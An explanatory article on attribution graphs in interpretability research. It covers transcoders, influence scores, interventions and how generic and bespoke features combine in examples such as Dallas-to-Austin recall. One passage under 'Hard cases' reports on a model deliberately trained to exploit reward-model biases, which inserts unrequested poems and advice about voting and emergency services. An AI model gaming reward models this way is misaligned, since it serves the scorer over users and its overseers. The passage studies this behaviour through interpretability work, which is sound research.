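# Generic and bespoke features in attribution graphs of language models

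## How an attribution graph is built and read

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model takes to produce one output from one prompt. It usually mixes general-purpose parts, such as one that makes the name of any capital city more likely ("say a capital"), with parts about a single subject, such as "Texas". How do the two kinds combine to produce an answer, and how much of the graph is general-purpose?

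The parts of an attribution graph are components of a second network, which researchers train to imitate portions of the original model. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the method in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the procedure and develops it mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

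### Tokens, layers and neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. For any prompt, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model computes the scores through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a long vector called the residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that token). Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers added.

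Each layer has two main components, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position, and these weights make up its attention pattern. The head then applies a linear transformation to the contents of those positions and adds their weighted sum to the current position. The MLP works within a single position. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

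Describing a model's computation neuron by neuron is difficult because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, add that neurons often have nonzero values, which makes it hard to decide when one is active. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many of the learned units used in place of neurons are "neurons in disguise", and builds attribution graphs directly from neurons.

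### What a cross-layer transcoder learns

Both Anthropic papers replace the neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for all of the model's MLP layers. The transcoder's units are called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name.

The encoder decides how active each feature is. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations at that layer are

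$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

where $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ is a learned matrix with one row per feature, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder turns active features back into MLP outputs:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, and $W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features in layer $\ell'$ contribute to layer $\ell$. The sum makes the transcoder "cross-layer", meaning that each feature reads from one layer but writes to that layer and every later one, with a separate vector for each.

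Training jointly minimises the squared error $\|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2$, summed over the layers, and a sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with each feature's activation but levels off, so it works roughly like a fixed penalty for each active feature. This produces a very large dictionary (the full set of features from one training run), of which only a small fraction is active at any moment. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with 235 active.

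A transcoder learns its features without labels, so researchers label each one afterwards by looking at the passages of text that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. Features in early layers tend to be easy to label, since many respond to one word or a few related words. Late layers contain many output features, which are named "say X" after the token or class of tokens they make more likely. The middle layers hold the more abstract features, and Ameisen and colleagues often had to look at a feature's neighbours in the graph before they could name it.

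A simpler design, the per-layer transcoder, has features that write only to their own layer. This affects feature counts, because models often repeat the same information in layer after layer to keep it strong, and a per-layer transcoder needs a new feature for each repetition. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb's, the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in layer 1, and the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. However, the graph with shorter paths no longer matches the model's causal structure, which includes those repetitions.

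### The replacement model

Replacing the real MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a replacement model, which runs like the original but uses features in place of neurons. The replacement model only roughly approximates the original because reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement's top-ranked token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts.

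To study a prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model that is valid only for that prompt. They run the original model and record the difference between each reconstruction and the actual value at each layer and position. They add this difference back as a constant, which becomes an error node in the graph. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the denominators used to normalise the residual stream, at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's output exactly. Because the error terms guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

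Freezing makes the direct interactions between features linear, because the MLP nonlinearities sit inside the features and the other nonlinear operations become constants. It also limits what the graph can explain. The graph can trace information that moved from one position to another, but it does not show why the attention heads moved it.

### Nodes, edges and influence

The finished graph has nodes for active features, for the prompt's tokens, for errors and for the candidate outputs. A feature that is active at two positions gets two nodes. Edges run from earlier nodes to later ones, and the weight of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

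$$a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source multiplied by a linear weight. That weight comes from following every linear route between the two:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,t}.$$

The source in layer $\ell_s$ writes a vector at each layer $\ell$ before the target's layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J$ carries each vector forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and the target's encoder vector $W_{enc,t}$ measures how much of the result lies in the direction the target responds to. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold, so the graph splits that activation into positive and negative contributions. Hanna and colleagues explain that one backward pass through the model yields all the edges into a given target.

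An edge captures only a direct effect. A feature may matter a great deal to the answer without touching it directly, so the method needs a measure that takes in indirect routes. Researchers first replace each edge weight with its absolute value and rescale, so that the edges into every node sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, with a row for each target and a column for each source. An entry of $A$ is then the fraction of a target's input that comes directly from one source, $A^2$ gives the same for routes of two steps, and so on. Summing over all lengths gives the influence matrix

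$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of $B$ is the total strength of all paths from one node to another, and the strength of a path is the product of the fractions along it. A node's influence on the output is its entry in the output's row, averaged over the candidate outputs in proportion to their probabilities.

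Suppose a made-up graph has four nodes: an output, a feature, a token and an error node. The output receives an edge of 6 from the feature and an edge of 2 from the token. The feature receives 4 from the same token and −4 from the error node. After rescaling, 0.75 of the output's input comes from the feature and 0.25 from the token, while half of the feature's input comes from each of its sources. The feature's influence on the output is therefore 0.75. The token's influence is 0.25 directly plus 0.75 × 0.5 through the feature, for a total of 0.625. The error node's influence is 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375.

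Two properties of this measure matter when dividing a graph into shares. It ignores sign, so a node that pushes against the answer counts as much as one that pushes for it with equal force. The influences also add up to 1.75 rather than 1, because a path counts once at every node it leaves or passes through. Even so, when Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, influence predicted the change in the output better than either the direct edge or the feature's activation did.

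### Pruning and supernodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then keeps the strongest remaining edges until they account for 98% of the total on a similar score. This typically leaves about one node in ten and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between keeping the important paths and keeping the graph readable, but the numbers have become a convention. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, uses both.

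A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes. Researchers then sort them, mostly by hand, into supernodes, which are groups of nodes that play a similar role on the prompt. For example, in a prompt that calls for the acronym of an organisation with "Digital" in its name, three features respond to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so they go into one supernode. On another prompt, the same features might belong in different supernodes. An edge between two supernodes is an average of the rescaled edges between their members, with more weight on members that get much of their input from outside their own group.

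Most published diagrams show a selection of supernodes, which are groups of nodes. The people who draw the diagrams decide which nodes to group, what to call each group and which groups to leave out. The work is slow. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, say that a typical graph for a short factual prompt on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 600 to 5,000 features, and they cite a figure of about two hours for an experienced person to read one graph. They instead run a handful of related prompts, record where each feature responds, and group the features by fixed rules.

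### Completeness and replacement scores

Two scores indicate how much of a graph consists of features and tokens rather than unexplained error. Ameisen and colleagues introduced both, and later work such as *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) has adopted them.

The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter, counting only the fraction of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. In the four-node example, none of the output's input comes from error, while half of the feature's does. With weights of 1 for the output and 0.75 for the feature, completeness is 1.375 / 1.75, or about 0.79. The replacement score is 0.625, the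 token's share of the total influence on the output.

An error node early in a path keeps the whole path from counting toward the replacement score but lowers completeness only a little, so the two scores can differ widely. On a prompt from a patent notice, cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries of 10 million features had nearly the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Pruning lowers both scores because researchers count the removed nodes as error.

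The case for neurons is also easiest to examine with the replacement score. A graph built from all of a model's neurons has a replacement score of 1.0 because nothing needs reconstructing, but it has far too many active nodes. A fair comparison has to hold the number of active units fixed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* did so on 30 prompts. At 10 to 100 active units, transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection beat the sparsified MLPs, but top-k transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active, did not. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that both of their transcoder designs clearly outperformed neurons on their measures. The newer comparison concerns standard transcoders, so the advantage of cross-layer transcoders stands for now. Neither score measures whether the labels are right or whether the original model uses the mechanism in the graph.

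### Interventions

To test whether the graph is right, researchers use interventions, in which they change features in the original model and record the effects. They may suppress a supernode, amplify it, or swap it for features taken from another prompt, such as replacing "Texas" with another state. If the graph is right, the nodes downstream should change and those on separate paths should mostly stay the same.

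A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, and adding its vectors at each of them during a run could count the same effect several times. The Anthropic team avoids this with constrained patching, which computes the altered MLP outputs in advance, holds them fixed up to a chosen layer, and lets the model run freely from there. Suppose the graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. Under this procedure, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, because the edge from A to B is calculated from the same fixed weights. The effects on C and the word are more informative. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

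The researchers must also judge how strongly to intervene on a feature. Setting it to zero often changes the output little, so they commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that the larger change is needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism. A successful intervention is therefore much better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

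### Open tools and the models they cover

Researchers outside Anthropic can now build these graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the first public library, circuit-tracer, on 29 May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as Anthropic Fellows, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate and annotate a graph without installing software. The library first supported two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Others built their own versions. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, and the research group EleutherAI released a separate library called Attribute. By August 2025 users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, according to a joint post by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others from five organisations.

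Coverage has since widened. The table combines information from the *circuit-tracer* package page and the library's change log, Decode Research's *Releases*, as of version 0.5.0 in April 2026.

| Model | Available dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Per-layer; cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Per-layer; cross-layer with 524,000 features |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Per-layer, top-k type |
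| Qwen 3, 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Per-layer; some cross-layer |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Cross-layer |

The Gemma 3 dictionaries come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). According to Neuronpedia, the library has also accepted almost any open model since January 2026, but a user still needs a dictionary for the model, and training one takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an Nvidia H100 processor takes about 210 hours for 2 million features on Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9B version. The *CLT-Forge* (2026) library is meant to make that training easier to scale.

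The table has no entry for Claude 3.5 Haiku or the 18-layer model, so replications of the Anthropic findings use other models with smaller dictionaries. Graphs from older software also need checking before reuse, because until a fix in January 2026, circuit-tracer overstated the error nodes for transcoders with a skip connection (an extra linear path around the features). This affected some graphs of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3. Frozen attention patterns are no longer universal. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in which attention has its own interpretable nodes, built with a method from the research group OpenMOSS.

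## What counts as a generic feature and what counts as a bespoke one

A generic feature has the same role on many otherwise unrelated prompts, while a bespoke feature is useful only on a narrow family of prompts, such as those about one person or place. Ameisen and colleagues traced a graph containing both kinds for an 18-layer model on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%, and two main paths lead to that answer. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and runs through "say a sport" features, which raise the scores of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at Jordan's name and runs through basketball features, which raise the score of "basketball" and lower that of "football". The "say a sport" features are more generic than a feature for the name "Michael Jordan" because they could contribute to the answer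 for any athlete.

Most features are harder to sort than these, partly because "generic" can refer to several different properties.

### Four tests

A feature might count as generic on any of these grounds:

- Breadth: it is active on a wide range of text.
- Recurrence: it appears in the pruned graphs of different prompts.
- Constant effect: wherever it appears, it changes the output in the same way.
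- Abstraction: it stands for a concept or a relation rather than a particular word or name.

The definition at the start of this section combines recurrence with constant effect. A researcher can check breadth and abstraction more quickly, by counting the texts that activate a feature or reading its label, but relying on them can lead to the wrong classification.

A feature's breadth, meaning how many prompts it is active on, can differ from its recurrence, meaning how many graphs it appears in. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual. Twenty of these (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only ten (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs. The other ten did not always have enough influence to survive pruning.

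A feature can also be broad because it has several unrelated uses. In the Michael Jordan graph, the group of features for his name includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Responding to both makes the feature polysemantic but does not make it general-purpose.

The clearest case of a component that recurs but has different effects involves attention heads rather than features. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small open model. In the first, Matthew and Robert are together, Robert gives someone a ring, and the model must supply the name "Matthew". "Inhibition heads" steer later heads away from the repeated name. In the second, the prompt lists objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. The same inhibition heads are active,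 but they spread their signal across all the colour words and slightly hurt the answer. Adjusting four heads to behave as they do in the name task raised accuracy on the colour task from 49.6% to 93.7%, so the inhibition heads can do the same job in both tasks but don't do it in the colour task without intervention.

Constant effect also needs a careful definition, because a cross-layer transcoder guarantees one version of it. The learned vectors of two features fix the strength of their direct connection through the residual stream, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. This weight is the same on every prompt. Prompts differ in how active the source feature is, where the attention heads carry its output, and whether the target feature receives enough other input to cross its threshold. Many virtual weights also connect features that are never active together, so they have no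 effect. The test is therefore informative only when it uses the feature's total effect on the output, which researchers measure by intervention.

Abstraction is the least reliable of the four. First-layer features for the "=" sign are very concrete, yet they raise the scores of simple numbers in many arithmetic problems. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues found a group of features for academic journals founded around 1960, an idea that no single word expresses and that few prompts involve.

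All of these tests also require a set of prompts to compare across. A feature that recurs in every addition problem and nowhere else is generic among addition problems but bespoke among prompts in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) separates comparisons within a task from comparisons between tasks. It calls a circuit (the set of model parts responsible for a behaviour) consistent if the same parts recur across examples of one task, and specific if removing it harms that task more than removing another task's circuit does. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific but not consistent. Preliminary results for learned features in Gemma 2 2B resembled those for neurons. Whether a part counts as generic therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides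 the model.

### Layer, position in the path, and importance

Generic features appear in more than one part of the graph. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. They found that features in the first and last layers tended to be specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared across languages.

Input features, which respond to particular tokens, and output features can both be either generic or bespoke. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the features for "capital" and "Dallas" are both input features, but only the "capital" feature is generic, because it is useful for questions about any country or state. Among the output features, "say a capital" is generic and "say Austin" is bespoke.

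A feature's importance is also separate from whether it is generic or bespoke. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "sport" group on the Michael Jordan prompt, the score of "basketball" fell sharply, and suppressing the "Michael Jordan" group had a similarly large effect. Each intervention changed the other group much less. The answer depends heavily on both a generic path and a bespoke one, which run in parallel. Uninteresting features can also be influential, such as those in an addition prompt that only indicate that the text is about numbers.

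### Hard cases

The "say Austin" feature is narrow, since it promotes one city's name, but features of the same type appear in other graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, the new graph had "say Sacramento" in the corresponding place. Birardi and Paulo's software sorts features into four such types, depending on whether a feature detects a particular word, detects a family of related words, responds diffusely to a relation, or promotes an output. They developed the rules on state capitals and applied them unchanged to questions about book characters, company founders and painters. To test the resulting groups, they suppressed the features for one entity and amplified those for another. The model switched to the intended answer in 73% of swaps between states but only 19% of swaps between paintings, compared with about 1% for random features in both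 domains. The types therefore carry over to new subjects, but with uneven success. It seems best to classify "say Austin" as bespoke and record separately that its type is generic, because a researcher who knows the type still has to find the feature that promotes "Austin".

Other features combine several concepts. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The prompt isn't about law, so only the "Texas" part of the feature matters to the answer, but the legal part might matter a lot on a question about Texas courts. Lindsey and colleagues call such features multifaceted, and point out that a feature can keep a consistent meaning while different facets of it matter on different prompts. The Texas-law feature is bespoke whichever facet matters, because both concern Texas. The classification is less obvious when the facets differ in generality.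 In the acronym prompt, features for the word "digital" contribute only the fact that it begins with D, which features for thousands of other words could also supply. A label such as "digital" describes what activates a feature, but whether the feature counts as generic depends on what it contributes, so features with the same label can make either generic or bespoke contributions.

Default circuits, which are active unless something suppresses them, raise a different difficulty. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku responds with an apology that it cannot find such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to "can't answer" features. These receive direct input from features that are active on any prompt formatted as a user–assistant conversation, so declining to answer is the default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people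 and for questions with known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model responds "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The "can't answer" features are generic among dialogues, where they push towards the same kind of reply whatever the subject, but not among all texts. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no dialogue around them, the model continued with "Pickleball". Counting how often features recur across graphs also undercounts these features. They are weak or inactive on the Michael Jordan prompt, and a standard graph displays only active features, so it can omit them even though suppressing them makes the answer possible.

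More features pass the constant-effect test when their effects are described more broadly, as a second default circuit shows. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Features for these biases were active in every dialogue. When a user asked for a one-line poem, they combined with poetry features to add a second, unrequested poem about the first. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the bias features combined with law features, and the model recommended calling the emergency services in 42% of samples and voting in 56%. Suppressing the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. One could say that the features pass the test because they always satisfy a reward model's bias, or that they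 fail it because they do something different on each subject.

### The argument for general parts

The case studies invite an argument about language models as a whole:

1. Features are the units with which the model computes.
2. Their labels correctly describe what they do.
3. Features shared with other prompts carry much of the influence on the output.
4. The prompts that researchers have traced are representative.

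Therefore, the model's behaviour is largely assembled from general parts.

Lindsey and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that the model "employs remarkably general abstractions that span multiple domains". But they explicitly reject the argument's last premise. They call their examples "a biased sample" and report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If prompts that rely on general, easily named concepts are also easier to trace, the published graphs will make models look more general than they are, and we can't check for this bias using only the successful cases.

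The main evidence for the first premise is that changing features changes the model's output in the expected direction, but this doesn't show that the model computes with those features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from presence in the network's activity to an explanation of its computation. They stress that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. They also cite a result on sparse autoencoders, which learn features by reconstructing a model's activity. Autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

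Errors in the units can also hide a general mechanism. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others warn in a joint post that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, a method that would cover every sum. Attribution graphs of addition instead show separate features for particular combinations of inputs. If the helix account is right, the transcoder has split one general mechanism into many features that look narrow.

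Labels are a problem for the second premise because a single prompt is often not enough to determine what a feature represents. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that peaks on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, and so looks like a detector for "is". They ran five related prompts and found that it also peaks on "the" and "as" when the word "capital" is about to follow, which makes it a "say capital" feature. Knowing where a feature is active also may not show whether it raises or lowers a word's probability. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a late feature that is active just before "Austin" but makes that word less likely. Even for addition problems, where researchers can test a feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several features when they worked only from examples of ordinary text.

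Counting can settle the remaining premise, the one about influence, once a test and reference class are chosen. But a large shared portion would not by itself establish the conclusion. Li and Subramani intersected the circuits for six tasks in Llama 3.2 3B and found 17 components common to all of them. Fourteen were entire MLP blocks, and the other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text, which carries no information about the task. Components like these may be necessary for almost anything the model does, so sharing them is poor evidence that two tasks use the same method.

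### The case for many narrow heuristics

The rival view is that behaviour rests on many narrow rules that each help on some inputs and fail on others. Its best-known statement is *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, which describes how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to patterns in the numbers and promote the results that fit them, and their combined effect produces the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues also point to concurrent work on a model that predicts legal moves in a board game, apparently in a similar way. They find arithmetic more surprising because no single heuristic is likely to cover all its possible results. Others have extended the idea well beyond arithmetic. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a post on the forum LessWrong by a writer called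 Sodium, whose title suggests that "(maybe) a bag of heuristics is all there is".

More recent support comes from *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which examines how models judge which of two measurements is larger. An account based on combining heuristics matched the models' behaviour better than the alternatives did. The paper notes that its methods do not rule out exact computation, and that a model may contain both heuristics and exact computation.

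The two camps disagree less about addition than their slogans suggest. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the same heuristics as Nikankin and colleagues, and proposed changing "bag of heuristics" to "graph of heuristics" because the simple rules feed into more complex ones. A heuristic solves only some cases of a problem, but it can still be generic if the model uses it on many different prompts. For example, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 covers only a small portion of arithmetic, but the model also uses it to predict dates in academic citations. Heuristics are therefore evidence against the general-parts view only if they are also confined to narrow families of prompts.

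### What turns on the answer

In what Merullo and colleagues call the most pessimistic case, a model handles every task with its own mechanism. Researchers could then find a circuit for each task and be no better off than if they had only the full model. Merullo and colleagues hope that a fairly small set of general building blocks explains most behaviour. In support, they report that the name and colour tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important attention heads, or 78%. They also note that circuits do not always overlap, since an earlier circuit for judging which of two numbers is greater has almost nothing in common with the one for names.

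It is easy to overestimate how much work generic features save, because bespoke features can make up most of the work even when they are a small part of each graph. Suppose researchers want to explain 1,000 behaviours, each involving 50 features. If every feature is bespoke, they have 50,000 to interpret. If 40 of the 50 come from a shared pool of 400, each graph is 80% generic, and the total falls to 10,400, of which 10,000 are bespoke. These numbers are invented, but more generally, once researchers know the pool, nearly all the remaining work is on bespoke features, and it grows with every new behaviour. Recurring types such as "say X" help because they allow software to sort many bespoke features without a person studying each one.

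General components are also harder to change safely. Li and Subramani warn that editing one to correct a single fact or behaviour may disturb every other task that relies on it. A bespoke feature takes effort to find and explains little beyond its own subject, but because it is so narrow, researchers can suppress it with less risk to the rest of the model.

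## Two-step factual recall in the Dallas example

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" mentions neither Texas nor Austin. A person would probably answer it in two steps, working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. A language model could do the same, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues concluded from its attribution graph that it uses both methods at once. Earlier research had found evidence of genuine multi-step recall, to varying degrees in different contexts. The graph adds a map of the parts involved, so we can ask which of them would also help with other capitals.

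### The path from Dallas to Austin

The two-step route has two branches that meet near the output:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features, which promote the answer.

There is also a shortcut from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypasses Texas.

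Three of the feature groups in this graph differ from those in the graph that Lindsey and colleagues traced for Oakland, and the others are the same in both.

| Group in the Dallas graph | Counterpart in the Oakland graph | Type |
|---|---|---|
| "capital" | Same | Generic |
| "state" | Same | Generic |
| "say a capital" | Same | Generic |
| "Dallas" | "Oakland" | Bespoke |
| "Texas" | "California" | Bespoke |
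| "say Austin" | "say Sacramento" | Bespoke |

Both steps of the reasoning depend on bespoke knowledge, namely that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The generic groups determine what kind of answer the model gives. Without them, the Texas features would support Houston as much as Austin. The shortcut is the most bespoke part of the graph, since it links one city to one answer.

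The labels make the groups look more uniform than they are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the analysis on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons instead of learned features. Tracing the Dallas question produced 257 neurons, and the 23 that the researchers picked out for their especially meaningful descriptions fell into the same six groups. But one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, while one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Learned features can be just as ambiguous. In Gemma 2 2B, 15 features that Birardi and Paulo labelled "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph reappeared as "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph, so at least part of that group is not specific to Austin.

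The intermediate step also appears on prompts about other places. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 prompts of the same kind for Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the unstated place and half with a country. They had another language model, GPT-5 mini, group the most influential features in each graph using descriptions of those features. It found a group for the unstated place on 97 prompts. On two of the other three, the features were present but GPT-5 mini missed them.

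GPT-5 mini had access to the prompt and the likely answers, which might have biased it toward finding a group such as "Texas". But in a causal test, setting the groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling them raised it, even on prompts that the model normally gets wrong.

### Suppressing one group at a time

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the two branches proved largely separate. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but barely affected "Texas".

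Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name the capitals of other states, while suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that were not capitals. These replacement answers are better evidence than the disappearance of "Austin", because almost any large disturbance can remove the original answer. When Birardi and Paulo intervened on random features in Gemma 2 2B, the original capital disappeared in more than 80% of cases, but the model hardly ever switched to the capital they were aiming for.

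*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports similar results in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without grouping anything by hand. Software sorts neurons into clusters according to which input words drive them and which outputs they promote, and language models then label the clusters. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a cluster labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Llama had apparently completed the first step and then output its result. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero instead lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. "Austin" may have stayed on top because of the shortcut or because other neurons also carry information about Texas, and this experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

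The best evidence that part of the capital step is generic comes from a single neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes an experiment on 50 questions about state capitals, in which the researchers scaled the most important "say a capital" neuron to between zero and twice its normal activation. In most of the questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron therefore recurs and has a consistent effect, at least among questions about US states. It may not do the same for countries, since its automatically generated description refers specifically to state capitals.

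### Replacing Texas with another place

Suppressing a group of features can show that it matters, but not whether the rest of the circuit can work with a different input. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento". They had not directly activated any "say Sacramento" features, so the rest of the model must have supplied the capital of California.

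The researchers also replaced the Texas features with features for places that are not US states. The model again gave the matching capital, but they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit active on the original prompt.

Edge weights could explain this. If the later features in this circuit have large weights from US states and smaller weights from other places, a country's features will need a higher activation to have the same effect. The capital step would then work for many kinds of place but best for US states, so it would be generic, but less so than the label "say a capital" suggests.

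Another possible explanation is that some answers are harder to produce. Birardi and Paulo found that even some US states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, hardly ever worked as replacements in Gemma 2 2B. They think this is because the model gives those capitals a low probability to begin with. A foreign capital is also an unlikely answer to a question about a "state", so it might need a stronger intervention even if the capital step worked the same way for all places. Inserting the same country into a prompt that asks about "the country containing" a city could separate the explanations. If the extra strength were no longer necessary, the wording of the original prompt would be the likelier cause.

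### Parallel paths in the Michael Jordan graph

The prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" requires only one step, because the sport is a fact about Jordan. On this prompt, the "say a sport" features favour sports in general, just as the "say a capital" features favour capitals in general, while the basketball features favour basketball in particular.

The two paths can produce the answer by adding their effects, without either path passing through the other. In a made-up example, the "say a sport" path adds 2 to the scores of both "basketball" and "football", while the basketball path adds 2 to "basketball" and subtracts 1 from "football". "Basketball" ends up with 4 and "football" with 1.

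The Dallas graph also combines a general path with a specific one, but its specific path first has to identify a place that the prompt doesn't name. The effects of the two paths may also not simply add, because a "say Austin" feature is active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. It could therefore need input from both the Texas features and the "say a capital" features.

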